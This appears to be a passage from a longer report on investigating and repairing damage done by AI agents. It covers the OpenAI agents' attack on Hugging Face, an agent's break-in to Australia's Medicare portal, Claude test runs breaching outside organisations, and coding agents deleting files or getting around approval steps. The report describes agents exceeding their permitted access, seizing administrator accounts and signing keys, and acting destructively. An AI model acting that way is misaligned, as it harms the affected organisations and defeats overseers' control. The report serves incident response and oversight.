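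The outside investigation did not assess whether either company's systems were clean. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they collaborated and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's repairs, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July and any other targets. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and worked from data that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

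OpenAI told them it chose 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator control of the message-board server that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. When they asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI said that assembling everything would take substantial extra time. It supplied most of what they wanted two weeks later. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the findings of its own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full outside investigation of an incident like this, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

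### A log that explains the attack may not show that a system is clean

To explain what the agents did, the investigators needed most of the important events, but not every message. If one message about the search for Hugging Face credentials was missing, they could learn about the search from a dozen others. A set covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board was enough to identify the main coordinators, the order of the attack and the agents' reasons.

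Certifying that a system is clean is much harder, because one forgotten account or program can let an intruder back in. Suppose a log covers 90% of what the agents did, and each of the 22 administrator accounts they created had an independent 90% chance of appearing in it. The chance that all 22 appear is 0.9²², or about 10%. Even with 99% coverage, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one account is missing.

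The sampling has the same limitation. In their second sample, the investigators could not find the author of one message out of 100 at all. That is a good result, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The board had about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so even a 1% rate would mean about 630 messages with no known author, any of which could contain the location of a stolen key.

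Descriptions of the agents' intentions do not fill these gaps, because even a cautious agent can leave a working password in a public file. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, which may be a fair reading of the log.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and that it had verified that its published software was clean. The first claim depends on how thoroughly the company searched. The second can be stronger, depending on how the company checked, which it does not describe. One method is to rebuild each package from trusted source code on a trusted machine and compare its hash with that of the published package. If the build process gives identical results each time, a match shows that the published package contains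 what it should, even without a log of the attacker's actions.

### Repairs, and why responders rebuilt the machines

Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew they had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters, improved its alerts and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

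OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July, its responders shut down the six groups of containers the agents had created, removed the 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They then wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Later they removed the message-board server from the research environment.

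Deleting known accounts repairs the system if responders have found every account, and they can usually get a complete list from the server. But an intruder with full control of a machine can change its files, its logs and the programs that produce such lists, so a check run on that machine may wrongly report that everything is normal. Checking what exists now can also miss things that have already been removed. OpenAI's timeline shows that containers and storage created by the agents were cleaned up at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but OpenAI does not say who did it.

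Rebuilding the machine avoids most of this investigation. The responder erases it and reinstalls it from a copy that the intruder could not have changed, so the responder doesn't need to know which files were altered. As with Grigorev's servers, this is practical when a written configuration describes the machine and the valuable data is stored elsewhere. Rebuilding takes time and interrupts service. Erasing the disk also destroys evidence, so the responder should save a copy of it first.

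Responders also have to replace every key the intruder might have seen, because a stolen key can still work after a rebuild. On 13 July the agents copied the key that OpenAI's server used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July agents in a separate test run found the key, along with code for using it, in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to create a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Reinstalling the server with the same key would have left it open to the same attack.

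A new installation can also have the old weakness or a different one. OpenAI's 6 July replacement server did not have the flaw responders had found, but two days later agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it.

The copy used for the rebuild has to be trustworthy too. The agents had replaced one trusted software image on OpenAI's server with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine had installed it, but if responders had rebuilt a machine from that image, they would have installed the agents' software.

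## When the damaged party does not hold the agent's logs

OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their records within days because both were already investigating. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare. The agency did not know there was anything to investigate until it received an email in September.

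The agent's operator (the organisation running it) has the session transcript, while the affected organisation has the server logs, the backups and the staff who know what the files mean. A repair usually needs material from both.

### What each side can see

A web server normally keeps an access log that records the time of each request, the sender's network address, the page requested, whether the request succeeded and how much data the server sent back. The log usually leaves out text submitted through forms, and it keeps no copy of the reply. If an agent sends a command through a search form, the log may show only an ordinary visit to the search page.

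The transcript should contain the command and the reply, but it covers only that agent, so it can't show whether someone else used the same flaw. It may also contain a password that the system's owner would recognise but the operator's staff don't. If the agent overwrote a value without reading it first, only the owner's records can supply the old value.

Comparing the agent's transcript with the server's log can reveal gaps in either. Suppose the transcript contains 200 kilobytes of files downloaded in one hour, but the log shows that the server sent 9 megabytes to the agent's address in that hour. Either the transcript is incomplete or something else was using that address.

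### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. The agent broke into the site between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June.

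Most other accounts, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, date the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 4 am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 11 am on 18 June in San Francisco. But if someone at Services Australia had searched for 18 June in a log kept in local time, the search would have ended four hours before the access.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its old agent runs for similar behaviour. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on 11 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs.

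According to the email, the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

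Nobody at Services Australia opened the email for almost 36 hours. The security team began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day with help from its penetration testers, who test systems by attacking them. The agency took the portal offline at 6 pm on 15 September. It also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, which asked OpenAI the next day for more context about what the agent had done.

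OpenAI could therefore establish how the agent got in and what it received, while Services Australia could confirm the flaw and fix it. On 18 September, Services Australia staff were still checking their logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI had reported. This check was valuable because OpenAI's assurances depended on its own transcripts being complete.

A briefing for the minister that day reported no evidence of access to patient records, personal information, credentials "or data", although OpenAI's email had already listed program files and settings. Six days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly that the agent had accessed non-public files. People deciding what to repair should see the original notice as well as a summary.

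### What the delay cost

The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. For most of that time, OpenAI either had not found the incident or had not reported it. The email arrived only about five days before the flaw was closed. Anyone else could have used the same flaw during the 88 days. OpenAI's transcripts can't rule that out, so Services Australia would have to search its own logs for the whole period.

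At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach of the Australian government health portal might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese had already said the government's investigation would examine why its systems failed to detect the agent.

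Services Australia still had logs to review in September, and the published timeline does not mention any that had expired. But the delay could easily have outlasted them. If the agency had kept logs for 30 days, the relevant entries would have expired on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI found the incident. With 90 days, they would have expired on 17 September, six days after staff opened the email and five days before a call that the Signals Directorate had arranged with OpenAI's security team. Anyone who receives such a notice should copy the logs before checking the claim.

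The known extent of the activity also grew. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. An agency that had stopped checking after Marles's statement would have had reason to start again.

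### How Anthropic searched its old test runs

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents within a week of starting its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest incident was already about three months old.

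The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed were affected, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet. This method, like the search for the message board's address in the Hugging Face investigation, catches runs that a search for known attack methods would miss.

According to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and sent notices to the organisations three days later, but had not reached one of them when it published its findings. In the Medicare case, the gap between discovery and notice was about a month. Transcripts can contain a victim's network address but not its name, and the address may lead only to a hosting company, which then has to pass on the message.

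Irregular, an Israeli AI security company, set up the test environment, and Anthropic notified the company too. An outside test provider may have network logs that the model's developer lacks. If their records differ on where an agent connected, the affected organisation needs to know.

One incident could have spread further. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reports that Claude published a malicious Python package (code bundled for other programmers to use) and that a security company's systems were compromised after the company installed it.

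The transcript of such a run should show what the agent put in the package, but it will show who installed the package only if the package reported back. Owners of machines that ran it would need its name, version and hash, and the times when it was available. They could then search their installation logs, find out what the code could read on each machine, and replace any credentials it might have taken. Removing the package would not protect credentials that the code had already sent elsewhere.

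At the Australian hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. An agency can't easily check this against its own logs, because it doesn't know which IP addresses Anthropic's agents used. If operators published those addresses and the dates they were in use, website owners could search their own logs for visits. Attackers might also learn from the list, so operators might prefer to give it to national cyber agencies.

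### A German wiki and agents with no known operator

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct much of what happened from public records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits there in the previous decade. Some pages had since disappeared, and the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

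An edit history is a kind of journal that usually keeps the earlier versions of each page, so the owner can restore the text from before an agent's first edit without seeing the agent's transcript. Later writes cause little trouble on a site with two edits a year, since someone can check each legitimate one by hand.

A wiki's edit history is much less useful for identifying who was responsible. Many wikis record a network address when someone edits without an account, but that address often belongs to a cloud company with thousands of customers. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company did not immediately respond to questions about what it had known and why it had waited.

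OpenAI's agents had written to other outside websites too. The owners of those sites could not learn this from DSEwiki's history, and the owner of a dormant site may not check the site for years. Only the operator can search its transcripts for every address where its agents posted.

In other cases no operator has come forward. *Incident Investigations*, a list published by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, includes two cases from October 2026 marked "Model and operator unknown". In one, an agent trying to answer a test question about a piano recording split its code across 42 web addresses. A website owner who finds traces like these has nobody to ask for a transcript. If the agent got past the site's defences, the owner has to assume that it read everything it could access.

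The person harmed may have no logs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant's transcript might name that customer, and the gym's booking system might show the original place in the queue. The customer would have neither record and might assume that the class was full. To repair this, the gym would have to restore the place and tell the customer what had happened, and perhaps offer another class if that one was over.

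### Why restoring a backup does not repair a leak

At the gym, someone could restore the waiting list. After a disclosure, the original data is usually still in place, but another party now has a copy. Restoring a backup doesn't remove that copy, and it could bring back a password that staff had replaced after the leak.

Organisations must work out what a reader could do with each item. A stolen password needs replacing, and staff should check whether anyone has used it. If the file contains personal information, the people concerned may need a warning so they can watch for fraud. Program code can reveal other flaws, so developers should look for them before someone else does. Services Australia set up a team to fix coding flaws in its statistics services, and the minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer government platform.

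The settings files in the Medicare case were worth checking separately. OpenAI reported no access to credentials, but settings files often contain passwords for databases and other services, sometimes under names an outsider may not recognize. Services Australia could compare the exact text the agent received with its own list of credentials. If it couldn't get that text, the safest course would be to replace every credential in those files.

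The operator's transcript may also be a copy of the leaked data, because it contains whatever the agent read. Deleting it immediately would protect the data but destroy the best evidence of what leaked. The operator should first restrict access to the transcript and give the affected organisation the relevant part. They can then agree on a deletion date. They also need to trace copies in backups, in reports by other AI models and in any material set aside for training.

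### What an incident notice should contain

OpenAI's email described the agent's actions in outline, but the government still had to ask for more context. A more useful notice would include the following:

| Information | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end times, with the time zone | Search the right part of the logs and find a backup from before the incident |
| Source network addresses | Separate the agent's requests from other visitors' |
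| Accounts, passwords and tokens used, or confirmation that there were none | Disable them and check for other uses |
| The exact requests that got the agent in | Reproduce the flaw, close it and look for anyone else who used it |
| Every file or record the agent read | Work out whose data leaked and which credentials to replace |
| Everything it created, changed or deleted, with old values if the transcript has them | Remove leftovers and restore what is missing |
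| Copies the operator holds, who has seen them and when it will delete them | Tell affected people where their data is and follow up on the deletion |
| How the operator searched, and any gaps in its records | Judge how much weight to give a finding of "no evidence" |
| A contact who can open the transcript | Get answers without going through a general inbox |

An administrator who knew the name and location of the test file on the Medicare server could find it in a minute, save a copy as evidence and delete it. Otherwise, someone would have to compare the server's files with a clean copy of the software and investigate every difference.

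An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that organisations also record an agent's identity, its owner, its permissions at the time and the reason each action was allowed. Most of this helps the operator more than the victim. Permissions are an exception when the agent used a real account, because if the logs are incomplete, they still show everything the agent could have reached.

The operator can make contact with just the time, the address and the flaw, and send the rest later. Those details are enough for the recipient to save its logs and fix the flaw. The operator should also telephone or go through the national cyber agency, since an email to a public inbox may go unread over a weekend.

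### Operators' reasons for holding back

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Kwon, to the inquiry. Kwon explained there that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected parties. This was partly reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and OpenAI had a lot to review. It was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search around 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations. But it could have sent a short warning about a case it had already found before finishing the full review. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information.

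Sharing a transcript is harder than sending a short notice. A single run may contain data from several organisations (the Medicare agent had tried another government body first), so sending each of them the whole transcript could cause a second leak. The operator can avoid this by giving each organisation only the tool calls and results that concern its own systems. Someone outside the operator should be able to check the selection, because the recipient could not detect an accidental omission.

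A transcript may also contain a working attack, which is a good reason not to publish it while other systems have the same flaw, and perhaps not to send it to a shared inbox. The owner of the vulnerable server should still receive it, because they need it to test the repair. Services Australia's staff had to confirm the flaw before taking the portal offline, and having the exact request would probably have made that easier.

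Companies may also want to protect their test questions and the model's reasoning. Most repairs need neither, so the operator can remove them from the logs and leave the commands, times and results. The reasoning helps when the results are hard to interpret, as with the encrypted archive in the Hugging Face attack. The operator could then let the victim's investigators read the relevant reasoning without giving them a copy.

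Legal risk gives operators a stronger incentive to say little, because a detailed notice is also evidence against the company that sends it. Australia is trying to change that incentive. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. They include mandatory reporting by a deadline, though its length is still unclear. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, a new regulator would enforce the rules, and government departments must survey their systems for weaknesses by March 2027. A deadline would have shortened the wait in the Medicare case, but the agency would still have needed the times, addresses and file names to finish its checks.

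The affected organisation may also want secrecy. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Delaying publication briefly can be sensible until a flaw is fixed, but this need not delay the private notice. After the fix, a public announcement can reach victims the operator could not identify.

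## What 128 public reports say about recovery in coding agents and other harnesses

Services Australia had to ask OpenAI what its agent had done, but people who run a coding agent on their own computers usually have the session transcript on the same machine. Many harnesses also have an undo function. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public reports of what happened when people relied on such records and functions in real work. Of the 128 reports he graded, 19 described a full recovery.

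### Fifty systems and eight mechanisms

The study covers 50 systems in three groups. Twelve are open-source runtimes, such as OpenHands and n8n, which keep agents working over long periods. Another 26 are coding harnesses, including OpenCode and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The other 12 are research runtimes, most of which were built to test a recovery method. Hapuarachchi stopped collecting evidence on 9 November 2026.

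He looked for eight recovery mechanisms in each system. The table covers the 38 runtimes and harnesses and leaves out the research group.

| Mechanism | What it does | Systems that at least document it | Systems with a report of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint or resume | Continues an interrupted run from a saved state | 37 | 27 |
| Retry or timeout | Repeats a failed step, or stops one that takes too long | 38 | 20 |
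| Rollback or undo | Reverses the agent's own changes | 34 | 15 |
| Compensation | Offsets effects in outside systems | 2 | 0 |
| Validation gate | Checks a result before accepting it | 38 | 7 |
| Human approval | Asks a person before an action, or lets a person interrupt | 37 | 22 |
| Sandbox | Limits what the agent can reach | 37 | 12 |
| Trace log | Records the run so that someone can use the record for recovery | 38 | 25 |

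For each mechanism in each system, Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest public evidence he found. The grades above "not found" are, from lowest to highest, a description in the documentation, a demonstration, a measurement in a paper, and a report by an identifiable person who had used the mechanism in a real run. Only the top grade has an outcome, so each of the 128 reports stands for one mechanism in one system. If users had posted 200 complaints about a harness's undo function, they would count once, the same as a single complaint.

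Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did the first grading separately, using rules Hapuarachchi had fixed in advance. They gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. AI agents then settled the disagreements without knowing which model had given which answer, and rechecked all the top grades. Hapuarachchi then compared every grade and outcome with the evidence himself, but no second person did so independently. The outcomes involved a good deal of judgement. In 35 cases, the models agreed that someone had used a mechanism in a real run but disagreed about how it had turned out.

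He also graded the strength of the public evidence that people use each system. Seven runtimes and harnesses had evidence of sustained use by an identifiable operator, though for six of them it came from a single operator's own account. For 11 of the 12 research runtimes, he found benchmark results but no public report of anyone operating them.

### What happened in the 128 reports

Besides the 19 full recoveries, Hapuarachchi counted 54 partial ones, 45 failures and 10 unclear outcomes. Checkpoint and resume functions fully recovered 1 of 27 runs, partially recovered 13 and failed in 13. In typical reports, users had to delete old locks (markers that stop two programs from using the same session at once) by hand before they could resume a session, or the session came back without its settings. Rollback fully recovered 1 of 15 runs.

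Of the 22 reports involving human approval, 7 described full recoveries and 9 described failures. Some users had interrupted an agent that was stuck in a loop. In other cases the agent got around the approval step, or the user approved something destructive. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to set up a project and clicked "allow always" when a package installation got stuck. The agent then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents without asking, on the user's home folders.

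Trace logs led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and failed outright in none. A stored transcript or event log let the person diagnose the problem and repair the run. Retries, validation gates and sandboxes led to full recovery in only 3 of 39 reports.

All these outcomes describe the run, but someone with damaged data also wants to know the state of their files. A crashed session may fail to resume even though every file is intact, and a session can resume without error after the agent has deleted half the files in its folder. The rollback reports are more relevant to damaged data than the reports on resuming a session, but there are only 15 of them.

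No harness or runtime offered compensation for effects that an agent had already caused in outside systems. Langflow and Letta came closest, but they only clean up their own writes when a later step fails. If an agent emails the wrong 300 customers, somebody has to work out the correction from the log and send it by hand. Six of the research runtimes describe compensation, and three have benchmark results. Hapuarachchi discloses that he co-wrote one of the research runtimes, which is about compensation, so he has an interest in this gap, but anyone can refute his finding by naming a harness with the feature.

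### Why the comparison favours logs

These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from operators is GitHub issues, where users mostly report bugs. Suppose people use an undo function 10,000 times and it fails 100 times. If 15 of them post about a failure and one posts about a success, the public record shows 1 success in 16 for a function that works 99% of the time. Hapuarachchi gives the same warning and thinks successful recoveries are probably underreported. He also ran a stricter count that required at least one source outside the project and its vendor. Of the 128 reports, 122 qualified, but this is weak confirmation because any GitHub user who files an issue meets the requirement.

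GitHub issues probably also make logs look better than undo functions. People report an undo that fails, but they may not mention reading a log and learning nothing from it. When a log does help them find a bug, they quote it in the report. These habits would produce some of the difference even if logs and undo functions were equally reliable.

A log also has to do less than an undo function, which must restore the files by itself. The log only has to help a person, who may then retype a paragraph, change a setting or fetch an old copy from a backup. A successful repair counts in the log's favor, although much of the missing content may have come from elsewhere. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to ask people to repair the same damage, some with only a log and others with only an undo function.

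The individual failures are better evidence than the totals, because several products' own documentation describes the same gaps.

### Undo that removes too much or too little

Aider is a coding agent that saves its work in Git, a version-control system that stores successive versions of a project as commits. Hapuarachchi cites a user who ran Aider's `/undo` command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the program commits each of its edits. Before it edits a file, it also commits any changes the user has already made there, which protects them. But anything the user types into the file afterwards has no commit of its own, so an undo that replaces the whole file with the version from before the agent's edit will erase it.

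Aider appears to have closed this gap. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a third party's reading of the code, describes an `/undo` command that stops if the affected files contain uncommitted changes. The user can then copy their own work elsewhere, reverse the agent's edit and put the work back. The manager of the shop with the wrong price needed a similar check.

A Kilo Code user had the opposite problem. The revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents, which handle parts of the task. A partial revert can leave a project in a worse state than no revert at all. Suppose the main agent renames a function from `getPrice` to `fetchPrice`, and a sub-agent updates the twelve files that use it. Undoing only the main agent's edit restores the old name, but the twelve files still call `fetchPrice`, which no longer exists. The program would probably show an error the next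 time it ran. If the sub-agent had instead changed a number in a settings file, the leftover edit could go unnoticed for months.

Cursor, the harness that PocketOS was using, has had the same gap. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone replying for the company called it a known issue and recommended `git reset`. The `--hard` option, which makes the command change the files themselves, also discards the user's own uncommitted edits to files Git tracks, so the user should copy the project first.

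### What checkpoints leave out

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. However, checkpoints normally cover only changes that Claude makes with its own file-editing tools. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo a shell command that deletes or rewrites a file, and it does not undo most sub-agents' edits. It also skips symbolic and hard links, which make the same file available at more than one path.

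Claude Code's restore menu offers to restore code only if the tool saved a file edit after the chosen point. If a shell command did all the damage, the menu offers only to restore or summarise the conversation, and a user in a hurry might conclude that no files had changed. Claude Code also reports how many linked files it skipped but not which ones. To get their names, the user has to turn on debug logging before restoring.

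Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, also misses changes made by shell commands, as well as those made through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its documentation warns that if a user edits a file after the agent has taken a snapshot of it, returning to that checkpoint erases those edits. The Aider user lost work in much the same way.

IBM's coding agent, Bob, takes snapshots before it changes files, according to IBM's *Rollback*. The snapshots leave out database files, logs, images, archives and `.env` files (which often hold passwords and other settings), as well as anything the project tells Git to ignore. This saves space and keeps passwords out of extra copies, but Git often doesn't have these files either, so a lost `.env` file may be in neither Bob's snapshots nor the project's history. IBM also suggests deleting old task conversations to free memory, but this deletes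 their snapshots too, so anyone still looking for a missing file should keep those conversations.

Copilot's command-line tool takes a broader copy. According to GitHub, it saves a snapshot of the workspace whenever the user enters a prompt, and it needs a Git repository with at least one commit. This snapshot should cover workspace files that a shell command later changes, because it doesn't depend on which tool makes the change. The snapshot would not have helped the Gemini CLI user whose agent deleted home folders outside the project.

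Undo functions can also fail silently. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reports that Google's Antigravity agent ran a script that left the files empty, and that Undo produced neither a result nor an error. This is one user's account, and someone who replied on the forum could not reproduce the problem. The user asks that the agent read each file completely before opening it for writing, which suggests that the script opened the files first. Opening a file for writing often empties it immediately, leaving the script nothing to copy. A person who sees file sizes drop to zero should stop the script before it reaches the remaining files.

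### Recovering files from session transcripts

Transcripts can sometimes supply files that checkpoints don't cover. In a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, rikk3rt writes that Claude Code deleted his research notes and plans with `rm -rf` because it had not noticed a symbolic link in his notes folder. His backup had not run for a month. More than 80 files were spread over at least 20 sessions, so he wrote a program to extract them from the transcripts. He says he recovered the files.

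Someone asked why he had not used Claude Code's `/rewind` command. He replied that he understood it to work only with files edited in the same session. It would also have failed because a shell command had deleted the files.

He published the program as *claude-file-recovery* under his name, Rikkert ten Klooster. It finds every tool call that wrote, edited or read a file and replays these calls in order. A write supplies the complete new contents. An edit replaces one piece of text with another. A read supplies whatever the tool returned, which appears only in the result, so the program has to match each read request with its result. The user can stop the replay at a chosen time, such as just before a bad edit, and save the recovered files in a separate folder.

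Other people in the discussion had asked Claude to search its old transcripts. One had lost work to `git clean`, which deletes files that Git is not tracking, and wrote that Claude eventually found all of it. This is convenient for a few files, but Ten Klooster thought his sessions were too long for a model to process at once, and he wanted a program to track what it had already extracted. In the documentation for a similar program, *csift 0.10.4*, the developer complains that agents search the raw transcripts with improvised scripts and get the result "subtly wrong". The developer also claims that csift can restore a file's exact bytes at any point in time, but this is true only for contents that the transcript recorded.

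Claude Code's transcripts contain a lot of this material. They store tool inputs and results in full, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, a page about connecting Claude Code to an open-source monitoring system. If a result is long, the text in the conversation can be shorter than the separately stored output, so anyone looking for a lost file should check both. Claude Code can also send telemetry, a stream of usage events for monitoring. By default, these events omit tool inputs and cut content off at about 60 kilobytes, so a company that keeps only the telemetry may know how often an agent edited files without knowing what it wrote in them.

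Full contents also make transcripts sensitive. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores them unencrypted, including any password that a tool reads or a command prints. If someone has lost a `.env` file, the transcript may hold the only remaining copy, unless the harness has already deleted it under its retention setting. They should remove the passwords from any copy they send to a colleague or support engineer.

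### Rebuilding a four-line file

An invented example shows how much a person can recover from a transcript. A car rental company keeps a file called `fees.txt` with its charges for a late return ($20), an extra driver ($15), a child seat ($8) and cleaning ($50). An agent reads the file, edits two lines and runs a script, `raise_fees.py`, that adds $2 to every fee. It then deletes the file by mistake.

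| Step | What the transcript contains | Fees in the real file | Fees in the rebuilt file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole file | All four lines | 20, 15, 8, 50 | 20, 15, 8, 50 |
| Edit the late-return fee | "Late return: 20" and "Late return: 25" | 25, 15, 8, 50 | 25, 15, 8, 50 |
| Edit the child-seat fee | "Child seat: 8" and "Child seat: 10" | 25, 15, 10, 50 | 25, 15, 10, 50 |
| Run `raise_fees.py` | The command and "4 fees updated" | 27, 17, 12, 52 | 25, 15, 10, 50 |
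| Delete the file | The command | No file | 25, 15, 10, 50 |

The rebuilt file matches the original only up to the point where the script runs. After that, every fee in the rebuilt file is wrong, although the file looks complete. The message "4 fees updated" is a warning that something is missing. Many scripts print nothing, so the person would have to notice from the command alone that something else had run after the last edit.

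A person may still be able to fill the gap if the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, because the transcript probably contains its text. Running the script on the rebuilt file in a separate folder gives 27, 17, 12 and 52. If the script took its figures from a web page, the page may have changed since. Some commands include all the information needed to repeat them. For example, `sed -i 's/50/60/' fees.txt` replaces the number 50 with 60, and a person can run it again on the copy.

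Later edits can expose a missing change. Suppose that after the script ran, the agent changed "Extra driver: 17" to "Extra driver: 18". The rebuilt file has 15 on that line, so the replay cannot find the text to replace. A recovery program should stop there and tell the user. The edit also shows that the fee was 17 by then, which is a clue to what the script did. But if the agent had only changed "Cleaning" to "Full cleaning", the replay would have found that word and continued, leaving the wrong fees in place.

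The example also depends on the agent having read the whole file, and agents often read only part of a long file. If this agent had read only the first three lines, the transcript would not contain the cleaning fee, and no replay could recover it. If it had read none of the file, only the late-return and child-seat lines could be recovered, from the two edits. The record of a full-file write also doesn't include the text that was replaced.

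Reversing an edit is easier when the file still exists, because the person can replace the new text with the old. This can go wrong if the edit changed the same word throughout a document. Suppose an agent changed every "colour" to "color", but a few quotations already used the American spelling. If the person knows only which word replaced which, changing every "color" back would alter the quotations too. To avoid this, they need the document's full text from before the edit, either in an earlier copy or in a transcript entry.

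Transcripts also lack anything the user typed in another program unless the agent later read the file. Ten Klooster could check for this by comparing his rebuilt notes with the month-old backup. Notes unchanged since the backup should match it exactly. Where a rebuilt note differs from the backup, he would have to decide whether it includes his latest work.

### Finding the step that caused the damage

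Replaying a file helps only if someone knows which file is damaged, so when a long run ends with a wrong result, someone first has to find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, taking the responsible step to be the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

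Hapuarachchi cites three benchmarks from 2026 that deliberately introduce faults into agents' work. One of them, *When Agentic Executions Fail*, is about locating faults from telemetry. Researchers who introduce a fault know where it is, so they don't need people to judge the cause from a log. Real failures can be harder to analyse because several mistakes may have contributed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to read their transcripts in August 2026, and its work contained omissions and invented details. A person should therefore check the step a model identifies as the cause before basing a repair on it.

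*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, treats locating a fault and recovering from it as separate subjects. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's euro prices as dollars at step 4, then updates the prices of 200 products between steps 30 and 60. Correcting step 4 would have prevented the damage, but that step changed no data. To restore the old prices, a person needs a record of each of the 200 updates and the price it replaced.

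Finding step 4 is still useful. The person then knows that all 200 prices have the same error, so they can calculate the right ones from the supplier's list and the exchange rate even if the old values are gone. They also know to check for anything else the agent did with the same list, such as placing orders.

If nobody can agree on the cause, the person can start from the damage by listing every tool call that changed a price and checking each product's price against the supplier's list. The list of tool calls should also include every script the agent ran in that period.

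## Controlled experiments on restoring files, Git repositories and databases

Most of the reports Hapuarachchi collected came from users reporting bugs, and few show exactly what the files contained before and after the recovery. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created the damage themselves by using tools to change small test files, Git repositories and databases. They then ran a chosen undo procedure and compared the result with the original state and with any work added since.

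### Three conditions for exact restoration

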